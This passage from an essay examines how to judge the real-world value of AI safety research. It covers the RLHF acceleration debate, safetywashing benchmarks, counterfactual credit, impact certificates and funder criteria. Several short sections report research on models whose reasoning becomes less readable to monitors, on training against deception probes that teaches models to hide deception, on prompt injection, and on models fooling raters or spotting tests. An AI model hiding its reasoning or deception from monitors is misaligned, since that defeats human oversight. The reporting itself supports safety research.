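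Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a clean comparison between RLHF and its alternatives. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and highly rated answers, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement modest, but the two models may also have differed in their original training data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. He took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were much worse, but his account of Sydney's training relied on an outsider's guess.

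Habryka and Christiano's estimates of the effect were closer than their opening positions suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2–5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that figure, and guessed that OpenAI could have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. He also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Habryka thought each extra dollar would speed up dangerous research perhaps three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. Both men said their own estimates were guesses.

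To establish that the research did net harm, Habryka has to show that ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF, that nobody else would soon have built RLHF or a good substitute, and that the lost time outweighs whatever researchers learned. His best evidence for the second point is that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano countered that John Schulman's group, which he believed had built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good.

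If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano is less responsible for the commercial boom, but he can also claim less credit for safety. One commenter argued that the research was therefore either neutral or harmful. Christiano replied that it matters when and how people do things, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. His position is consistent if RLHF had little commercial value in its early years, when safety researchers were learning from it, and if other companies would have had it by the time it became valuable. But he needs evidence that the early start produced better safety work. RLHF's wide use today doesn't help much, since it fits both Habryka's claim that RLHF was commercially important and Christiano's claim that others would have adopted it.

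### Safetywashing

A company can want RLHF without caring about safety, because customers prefer the resulting model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar overlap by examining whether the tests researchers use to measure safety also measure general capability. Safetywashing is their term for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

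The researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and the resulting score captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

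| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
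| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

By one count, around half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely correlated with capability. The correlation also depended on the scoring method. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

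A high correlation suggests that larger models will become more truthful on these tests anyway, so a developer shouldn't present a better score as a separate safety achievement. It doesn't show that truthfulness is unimportant or that a particular method fails. Researchers can test a method by comparing one model's results with and without it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this works in principle, but argue that people stop making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They blame safetywashing partly on public relations, grant applications, and the habit of treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research.

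The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3. More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One score from BBQ, a bias test, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers were misusing part of BBQ as a safety measure.

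*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied tests for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. One measure of accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests disappeared when the researchers increased the number of models from seven to 18, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small samples.

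These studies check safety benchmarks instead of trusting their names, as Ren and colleagues called for. They don't connect benchmark scores to real-world harm, and Wang and colleagues describe even their outside comparisons as stand-ins for that harm.

A method that makes a product more helpful or accurate attracts customers, so a company has reason to adopt it whatever its effect on safety. Companies adopt a safeguard that costs money and attracts no customers only out of concern about harm, fear of bad publicity or legal pressure. So the methods that spread most easily are often the ones whose adoption is the weakest evidence that anyone thinks they reduce risk.

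### When only cautious companies adopt

Costly safeguards may have a different problem. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out how good safety research could raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, or P(doom). The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use the models in their own research.
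2. High safety standards slow a company down.
3. Careless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose.

If all four hold, each new safeguard slows the cautious companies, and the careless ones pull ahead.

If a safeguard makes a cautious company safer but less likely to lead, its effect on total risk depends on the size of both changes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% if a cautious company leads and 5% if a careless one does, and each has an even chance of leading. The overall risk is 3%. If a new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 0.5% but reduces its chance of leading to 40%, the overall risk rises to 3.2%. If its chance of leading falls only to 45%, the overall risk drops slightly below 3%. In this example, the safeguard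 raises the overall risk only if it reduces the cautious company's chance of leading by more than about 5.6 percentage points.

The post's author thinks the second premise may be the weakest, and acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities even though their attitudes to safety differ. Some safeguards, such as Gemini's probes, also cost very little, and RLHF improved the product. The author's other possible replies are that even careless companies might adopt some safeguards, that customers and investors might prefer safer companies, and that a careless company might lose time to a serious failure. The author doubts that investors care much, since they rarely push for stronger safety rules.

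The evidence for uneven adoption is better. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. At the Seoul workshop, Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI reported that closed models had become much harder to jailbreak over the previous year, while models whose weights anyone can download remained easy to misuse. This gap is partly technical, because users can remove a filter from a model they run themselves. It therefore doesn't show that developers of open models care less about safety, or that the closed models became less competitive because of their protections.

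The post's author wants more money for advocacy and policy work, preferably without cutting research budgets. The author's best scenario combines strong research and enforcement. That makes sense, because a regulator can't require a safeguard that nobody has developed.

### Safeguards that lose value

A safeguard that lowers risk today may be less effective on the next model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check this text for signs of deception or sabotage. This only works if the written reasoning reveals enough of what the model is doing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a 2025 paper that called the technique valuable but "fragile".

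OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the new model's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But if monitors that read the reasoning raised some of those flags, the lower number is harder to interpret.

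OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. The safeguard became more widely used while one of its main sources of information became less useful. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

Other companies' choices could weaken the safeguard further. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the design and taking it further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

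The way a company uses a safeguard can also make it less reliable. At the Seoul workshop, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described experiments in which researchers used probes to detect deception and penalised the model for it during training. Heavier penalties mostly taught the model to hide the deception, either by justifying its cheating or by changing the activations that the probe reads. The training did produce honest work at some settings, but a company that trains against a detector can't trust it as much as before.

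Tests also lose value over time, and *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) lists rapid ageing among the known weaknesses of safety benchmarks. Continued use of a method over several model generations is therefore good evidence of adoption, but it is evidence of benefit only if someone measures the method's effect again on each new model.

### The missing evidence from real use

Bengio and colleagues identify a lack of evidence on how much anyone can reduce AI risks in real-world conditions, and on how to get different companies to adopt safeguards. They also find limited evidence on how well technical safeguards work across the many ways people use AI systems. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.

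Most available figures don't measure harm directly. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Developers' own results for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show that these attacks have become less successful, but attackers who get ten attempts still succeed fairly often. To estimate how much damage the improvement has prevented, researchers would need to know how many people try such attacks, which systems they target and what they do when they succeed. Bengio and colleagues suggest that better access to real deployment data, which the companies mostly hold, would help.

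## Credit, delay and what would have happened anyway

Suppose a company could show that its filter stops 100 cyberattacks a year that would have succeeded with no filter. The researchers who developed it can't necessarily claim credit for all 100. The company may have had a cruder filter ready, and another group may have been a few months away from the same design. The counterfactual contribution of a piece of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the cruder filter would have stopped 80 of the attacks, the research prevented 20 a year, and only until the time when someone else would have produced something as good.

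Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so this number is always an estimate. Governments have the same difficulty with every kind of research. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) published an agenda for studying the returns on research and development, and its foundational questions include what would have happened without a given investment and how to construct a credible comparison.

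### Priority, citation and participation

Scientific credit mostly follows priority, citations and participation, which are easier to observe than counterfactual contribution. A group that publishes a week before its rivals gets priority, but it has brought the result forward by only a week. A citation can come from a team that tried the method and rejected it, as with Anthropic's probe design. An engineer who spends a year on a safeguard has participated, but if an equally good colleague would otherwise have done the job, her counterfactual contribution to that safeguard is small.

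The usual forms of credit can also understate what someone did. A person who talks an engineer out of a useless safeguard over lunch may change a deployed system without appearing in a paper. A researcher who revives a forgotten method can't claim to have come up with it first, but without her it might have stayed forgotten for years.

### When several papers lead to one safeguard

Two groups tested inoculation prompting at the same time. If either had worked on something else, the other would still have published the idea. Each paper on its own therefore seems to have made little difference to whether developers heard of the technique, even if the two together made a large difference.

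In a chain of research, counterfactual estimates instead overstate the total benefit. If a safeguard needs all three papers in a chain, each paper's counterfactual contribution is the safeguard's whole benefit, so the three contributions add up to three times that benefit.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the shares add up. It considers every order in which the contributors could have arrived, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average. With two interchangeable papers, the earlier one adds everything and the later one nothing, so each gets half. Here are both cases for an invented safeguard that prevents 90 attacks:

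| Case | Counterfactual contribution of each paper | Sum of the contributions | Shapley share of each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Three papers, all of them necessary | 90 | 270 | 30 |

Shapley shares are a reasonable way to divide a prize, but a poor guide to what to fund next. If two of the three papers in the chain already exist, a funder who pays for the third prevents all 90 attacks. A funder who pays for the second of two interchangeable papers prevents no additional attacks. The second paper may still be useful, because it shows that the first wasn't a fluke, which may persuade an engineer to try the method.

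Much research probably brings a method forward by some months. Its contribution is then the benefit during those months. Suppose a safeguard is useful for L months before something better replaces it, and there is a probability q that another group would have produced it d months later. If the benefit is spread evenly over time, the share of the benefit that depends on the research is

c = (1 − q) + q × d/L

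If another group was certain to finish six months later and the safeguard has a useful life of 30 months, c is 6/30, or 0.2. This assumes the benefit is spread evenly over the 30 months, which it rarely is. A six-month head start does very little good if no dangerous model is in use during that time, and a great deal if a company releases one in the second month. Paul Christiano's defence of his early work on RLHF relies on a head start of this kind.

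### A formula for comparing projects

The value of a research project, judged by its effect on deployed systems, is roughly

V = p × s × r × c − h

- p is the probability that somebody adopts the method.
- s is the share of the relevant use that the adoption covers. A safeguard in one company's chatbot covers only that company's part of the market.
- r is the fraction of the harm that the method removes where people use it.
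- c is the counterfactual share, as defined above.
- h is the side harm, meaning the expected harm that the research adds, for instance by blocking legitimate users or speeding up a dangerous technology.

V is a fraction of all the expected harm of one type, so a project with a V of 0.01 removes 1% of that harm on average. The two invented projects below concern the same type of harm, and h is 0 for both. One is a classifier that a company could add to its product within a year. The other is a theory project that will most likely fail, but could change how nearly every developer trains its models.

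| | p | s | r | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term classifier | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.00072 |
| Long-shot theory project | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.00336 |

The classifier's c of 0.2 comes from the six-month head start in the example above. The theory project's 0.7 could come from a 60% chance that nobody else would have done the work in time and a 40% chance that another group would have done it a quarter of the way through the work's useful life.

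A funder who ranked the two projects by their chance of adoption would put the classifier first, at 60% to the theory project's 2%, even though the theory project's value is nearly five times as high.

That lead depends on numbers nobody knows well. If nothing else changes, the theory project falls behind once its p drops below about 0.0043, or one chance in 233. No evaluator can reliably tell a 2% chance of adoption from a 0.4% chance. Suppose a funder had backed 100 comparable long shots and nobody had adopted any of them. That would happen about 13% of the time if each project's true chance were 2%, and about 65% of the time if it were 0.43%. That record would favor the lower figure but wouldn't rule out the higher one, and few funders have 100 comparable projects to look back on.

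Errors in the other numbers matter just as much. If any three of the theory project's four numbers turn out to be 60% of what the funder assumed, the two projects are practically tied. Side harm could also change the ranking. If the classifier added 0.001 to the harm by blocking people who were trying to fix security flaws, its value would be negative, but a company would still be more likely to adopt it than the theory project.

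The formula also leaves out cost. A theory project that costs five times as much as the classifier would do slightly less good per dollar. And the factors aren't really independent, since a company is presumably more willing to adopt a method that removes more harm. The formula is still useful for finding where two people disagree. One may think the theory is unlikely to work, while the other thinks it will work but that somebody else is about to publish it.

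### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Someone who checked 50 such theory projects afterwards would expect 49 to have changed nothing. If they checked too early, the remaining one would look like a failure too. Two American studies from the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about basic research partly because one looked much further back than the other.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) covers 20 weapons systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers looked in each system for science and technology that its predecessor hadn't used. They asked the current users of an idea where they had got it, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the originator. They documented 710 "events", each a novel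 idea together with the work that tested it. The final report estimates that a more exhaustive search might have found two to three times as many. The teams looked only at work done since 1945 and had about three months for each system.

In 61% of the events, the researchers were aiming at a specific system requirement. More than 85% of the events in technology came after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. Only a few events counted as basic science. The report concludes that research was most likely to end in use when people deliberately tried to connect it to the problems of the military services.

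The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, had an obvious interest in a different answer. It sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, which follows five innovations back to their scientific origins: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). Its history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

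| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | US Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Subject | 20 military systems, compared with their predecessors | Five civil innovations |
| Earliest work counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| Main figure | 61% of events aimed at a specific system requirement | About 70% of events were research with no application in view |
| Conclusion | Research gets used when researchers work on the user's problem | Research without a mission provided the origins of all five innovations |

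The time limit explains a good part of the disagreement. In TRACES, about 70% of the basic research events, those without a mission, had happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events in mission-oriented research. If TRACES had stopped at 20 years, basic research's share of all events would have fallen from about 70% to between 41% and 53%, depending on how many of the other events were late development work.

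Even 41% is far more than a handful, so the time limit can't be the whole explanation. A new missile improves on an old one and shares most of its basic science, so comparing the two leaves that science out. The video recorder and the pill had no close predecessors. The TRACES teams also had considerable freedom to decide which research counted as having no application in view.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering was fairly open about these limits. According to the report's preface, basic research done for a specific assigned problem took about nine years to appear in a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A search that went back only to 1945 was bound to miss much of the undirected work. The Office also pointed out that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor.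 But the transistor was one of 710 events, and a simple count gives it no more weight than a minor improvement to a fuse.

The project also aimed to measure the return on research by relating the cost of each piece to the value it added. It never managed this, mainly because the advances worked together. The report describes an improved weapon as the product of 100, 200 or 300 advances, each fairly insignificant alone, so there was no obvious way to divide the value among them. This is the chain problem with hundreds of advances instead of three papers. More than 80% of the events were also used in more than one weapons system.

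Hindsight also concludes that the Department of Defense could not have relied on others to produce the knowledge that proved useful, but the evidence for this is weak. Between 1945 and 1963, the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion, so one might expect about 40% of the useful knowledge to come from those other sources. The teams found that 95% came from work the department had supported, directly or indirectly. But the department's involvement in that work doesn't show what industry would have paid for if the department hadn't.

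Both studies started from successes. They can show that basic research was part of the history of useful things, but they can't show how much basic or applied research led to nothing, which a funder would need to know to estimate p. Hindsight also found that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts at the time, which should make forecasters modest. In a sample of these cases, the researcher's peers disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually proved useful, and the researcher left the group and found money elsewhere.

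Funders still trace results this way, but *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* points out that it takes a lot of expert labour. Following citations by computer takes less. For AI safety, though, it would miss work done inside a company without a paper, and the step from a published method to a deployed one often happens that way.

The choice of time limit matters in AI safety too, although the field moves faster. Inoculation prompting would do well in a review after one year. A review of RLHF in 2020 would have found experiments with language models, but it would have been too early to include ChatGPT.

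### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical researchers usually put the delay between research and use at 17 years. *How long does biomedical research take?* traces this figure to three separate studies, each of which arrived at 17 years. The studies timed different parts of the process, with some overlap, so their agreement is partly a coincidence and not strong confirmation of the figure.

Estimates of the delay between research and its use depend heavily on which events are chosen as the start and end. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of studies of such delays, includes an estimate of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale, and a study of cancer trials at two American centres where the time from application to first enrolment was less than half a year. A claim that safety research takes, say, two years to reach deployment would have the same problem. The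 start could be the first idea, the first experiment or the preprint, and the end could be an internal trial or the release of a model.

*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, a paper on why that process might have taken 17 months instead of 17 years, draws on seven earlier case studies of medical advances. Some delay between discovery and routine use was inevitable and desirable, because people have to find out whether a treatment is safe, effective and worth its cost. The cases also included long delays that were harder to justify, and some very quick steps. After England decided in 2008 to screen for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous swellings of the main artery, the health service quickly extended the programme to about 300,000 people a year.

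An AI company can change how it trains a model within weeks of seeing a result, without being required to run anything like a clinical trial first. Rewarding fast adoption would therefore be a mistake if a slower process would have revealed side effects. Anthropic, for example, came to regard its early remedy for blackmail as risky.

### Paying for results afterwards

If forecasts are so poor, a funder could wait and pay for research that turned out to be useful. This would replace ex ante evaluation, which judges research by forecasts made before it is done, with ex post evaluation, which judges it by its results. Prizes already work this way, but most researchers can't work for years without funding in the hope of winning one.

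Impact certificates are meant to solve that problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, a 2022 blog post, compares the system to venture capital for charity. For a safety project it would work like this:

1. A group that needs $100,000 to develop a monitor sells certificates, which are shares in the credit for whatever good the monitor does.
2. Investors buy them in the hope of a profit, and the group does the work.
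3. Some years later, a foundation looks at what the monitor achieved. If it did a lot of good, the foundation buys the certificates for more than the investors paid.
4. If the monitor achieved nothing, the certificates are worthless and the investors lose their money.

The investors, rather than the foundation, now have to guess p, and they lose money when they guess badly. They may also know about people and projects the foundation would never have found. Denis Drescher, writing for a team that ran an early market of this kind, argued that a funder who expects a tenth of its projects to succeed would have to deal with only a tenth as many.

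The foundation still has to estimate everything else in the formula, including c. An auditor can confirm that a company uses the monitor, but this doesn't show that the company would otherwise have gone without one. Long delays also make the system expensive. If a theory project costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of success, investors need a payment of $5 million to break even. If they have to wait 17 years and want a return of 10% a year, they need about $25 million. They also need good reason to believe that the foundation will still exist and want to pay.

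Certificates also reward some projects that nobody should start. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) pointed out that a certificate's value can't fall below zero, so investors in a project that does terrible harm lose no more than investors in one that has no effect. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $1 million of harm. On average it does $800,000 of harm. But if a foundation would pay $1 million for the good outcome, the certificates are worth about $100,000 today, and the project can raise money even if every investor expects it to do harm.

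They were especially worried about work on catastrophic risks, where a project can do accidental harm by running a dangerous experiment, drawing attention to dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI laboratories. In the formula's terms, certificates pay for p × s × r × c, while other people bear h. Limited liability gives shareholders in ordinary companies a similar one-sided bet, but when a product fails, the harm to everyone else is not usually much larger than the shareholders' own losses.

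Drescher had already recognised this problem and designed a rule called attributed impact. The foundation would pay for no more good than one could reasonably have expected before the project began, so a gamble that had been expected to do harm would earn nothing even if it succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that the rule would work. Some funders would ignore it, or never hear of it, and buy results they liked. The price of a certificate depends on the most generous buyer, so careful funders can't bring it down by refusing to buy. Even a funder who tries to follow the rule will find it hard to judge a gamble fairly after seeing it succeed. In a discussion under *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Drescher wasn't confident that his proposed solutions were sufficient, and wanted to use five of them together.

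Drescher and his team replied that the danger isn't new. Anyone with money and a following on social media can already promise to reward a reckless project. Long-running prizes can also reward gambles that were bad bets at the start, but they don't routinely cause catastrophes. The team expected few investors to put serious money into a project that the main funders hadn't said they wanted. Their own market was a website they controlled, so they could delete a certificate, cap its value or shut the site down.

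The last point is the most convincing, though it defends only one supervised market and not the decentralised ones that other groups were building. The comparison with prizes is weaker, because prizes could slightly raise the chance of a rare catastrophe without routinely causing catastrophes. The team also had a stake in the answer. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had argued that nobody should be able to sell certificates for creating such a market, because its founders would be making a one-sided bet too.

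Readers suggested ways to make investors pay for harm:

- Participants could put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project turned out harmful. Somebody would have to set the amount in advance, which brings back the forecasting that certificates were supposed to avoid. A large deposit would also put off good projects that carry some risk.
- Participants could buy insurance that pays for the harm, as a trusted panel later judges it. The insurer would then do the forecasting. They would have to buy the policy before the project starts, when many of them don't yet plan to sell certificates.
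- Traders could bet against harmful projects by short selling, which pays off when a price falls. This doesn't work, because in the example above $100,000 is a fair price for the certificates, and anyone who bets that they are worth less will lose money on average.

Deposits and insurance could plausibly work for moderate harms, such as a safeguard that blocks legitimate customers. They are much less useful against the catastrophes that worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, because no researcher's deposit would cover one and insurers have no record of past cases to price from. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's objection doesn't apply to agreements among a project's contributors about how to divide credit, and they favoured experimenting with these.

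## The criteria that funders and laboratories use

Funders usually have to choose between proposals before anyone knows whether the research will work. Some ask applicants to say who might use the results, and others ask only for an argument that the work would lower risk. The largest funder mostly relies on the judgement of its own staff. Laboratories face a similar choice when they decide what their safety researchers should work on, and a team at Google DeepMind has explained its reasoning in unusual detail.

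### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants first sent in a short expression of interest, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging it:

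1. Relevant: the project tackles a well-defined problem within the fund's aims.
2. Feasible: the methods are clear, and the plan is realistic for the time and money requested.
3. Innovative: the work goes beyond incremental improvements to what exists.
4. Actionable: the project has tangible outputs and a pathway to impact, and the applicants have considered what industry or regulators need.
5. Likely to deliver: the team has the right expertise and a reasonable budget.

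The "actionable" criterion comes closest to judging research by its use, but applicants can meet it without naming a developer that wants their method. They have to explain how their findings will be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice". Because of the "and/or", a plan to publish the results and brief a regulator could be enough.

The form also gave applicants little room to describe a pathway. It had no separate section for one, so they had to fit it into their other answers, which were limited to 500 words on the problem, its importance, their solution and its novelty, 500 on deliverables and a timeline, and 200 on the budget.

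The innovation criterion can even lower the score of research that engineers would use. An engineer considering inoculation prompting might most want somebody to repeat the published experiments on a larger model with reinforcement learning. That project would be very actionable, but a reviewer could fairly mark it down as incremental.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It therefore rejected about 700 applicants based on the short form and only 41 after they had written a full proposal.

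Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's staff on their budgets, plans and theory of change, which explains why a pathway to impact is expected to work and lower risk. Staff who know what developers need can correct an academic's guesses, but a pathway written with their help is weaker evidence that the applicants know anyone who would use the result. The guidance required a panel independent of these staff to make the final assessment, and each of the other funders in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

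The coalition includes possible users of the research, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. New partners increased the fund from £15 million to £27 million, which is roughly £450,000 for each of the 60 projects.

Several winners' projects are far from being used in any product. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They will study, for example, how people could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make training more predictable. They still have to show that it works at a meaningful scale and that the predictability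 lets people steer what a model learns. To adopt it, a developer would then have to change a central part of its training process.

The institute picked these projects to illustrate the range of its awards, so they don't show what share of the money went to theory. They do show that reviewers would accept a long pathway as actionable.

Grant holders normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. At the end of the grant they submit a final report, and the institute checks whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. A project can pass this check even if nobody uses its result, and the guidance includes no later check on adoption.

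Applications are now closed. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but in August the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

### The Challenge Fund

The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security and misuse. Applicants had to show "clear pathways to impact" and propose research that would not happen without the grant, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

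The second requirement tests whether a project depends on the grant, not whether its result would be produced anyway. For example, a university group might need a grant to start work that a company is about to finish with its own funds. The group's project would meet the requirement but contribute very little.

The pathway could be short because the institute itself might use the research. It told applicants that their results could help it test models and advise on policy. For example, an applicant with a new test for cyberattack skills would be applying to a possible user of that test.

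### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends far more on AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications in 21 areas of technical research, with about $40 million to spend over five months. The organisation marked its preferences openly:

- It had eight favourite areas. One was control evaluations, which test whether a company's monitoring would stop a model that was trying to sabotage it. Others covered models that only pretend to accept their training, and practical uses of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).
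- Ten areas had no mark, including probes for monitoring models and theories of why models generalise as they do.
- Three faced a high bar: model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for this list. The first was that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might within a few years do most of the work of people such as analysts and programmers. If these agents had goals that conflicted with their developers' goals, people would need ways to notice and restrain them. Researchers can start on this today by provoking bad behaviour in current models and testing remedies.

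The second motivation was concern about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Many current safeguards work only while the AI can't outsmart the people in charge. A sufficiently capable model could deceive the people whose ratings train it, or recognise a test and wait for a real opportunity to misbehave. Open Philanthropy therefore also wanted fundamental research that might let people predict how a model will act in new situations.

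The high bar for new approaches to superintelligence seems at odds with this motivation. This may be partly because Open Philanthropy had to be able to judge the proposals. It admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew and was not an objective ranking of importance. It also had a favourite area, which was using a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of an output too rare to find by sampling. That work clearly serves the second motivation. Ordinary testing can't easily produce such estimates, as the arithmetic of one-in-a-million failures showed.

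Applicants first submitted 300 words, and Open Philanthropy could ask them to connect their project to either motivation, but it didn't ask them to name a user. Some of its rules for particular areas still brought research closer to deployment. Control evaluations had to use tasks similar to economically valuable work. In the area on harmful inputs, Open Philanthropy excluded inputs that merely confuse a model, because it expected more capable models to stop failing on them. Asking whether a problem would disappear anyway is a better counterfactual test than asking whether the researcher needs the money.

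Since then the organisation has grown very quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this work reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who earlier led the first RLHF project on language models.

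The update contains no scored criteria like those of the Alignment Project. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for fellowships with the technical team, gives a better idea of how staff think. Fellows may assess a possible project's importance (how much solving the problem would matter), neglectedness (how few people are working on it) and tractability (how readily more work would make progress). Neglectedness is a rough substitute for the counterfactual share, since in a crowded area someone else is more likely to have produced the same result soon.

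Funders also award much of the money without an open competition. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest based partly on its author's best guesses, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research. Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it receives no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to see. The $40 million planned for the 2025 call was about a ninth of what the organisation committed that year.

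Staff who know the field well can support a project that is promising but unlikely to succeed, without making the applicant invent a user for the work. But outsiders can't tell how much expected use counted in a decision, or whether the same staff would have judged a similar proposal from a stranger the same way.

### Schmidt Sciences and the National Science Foundation

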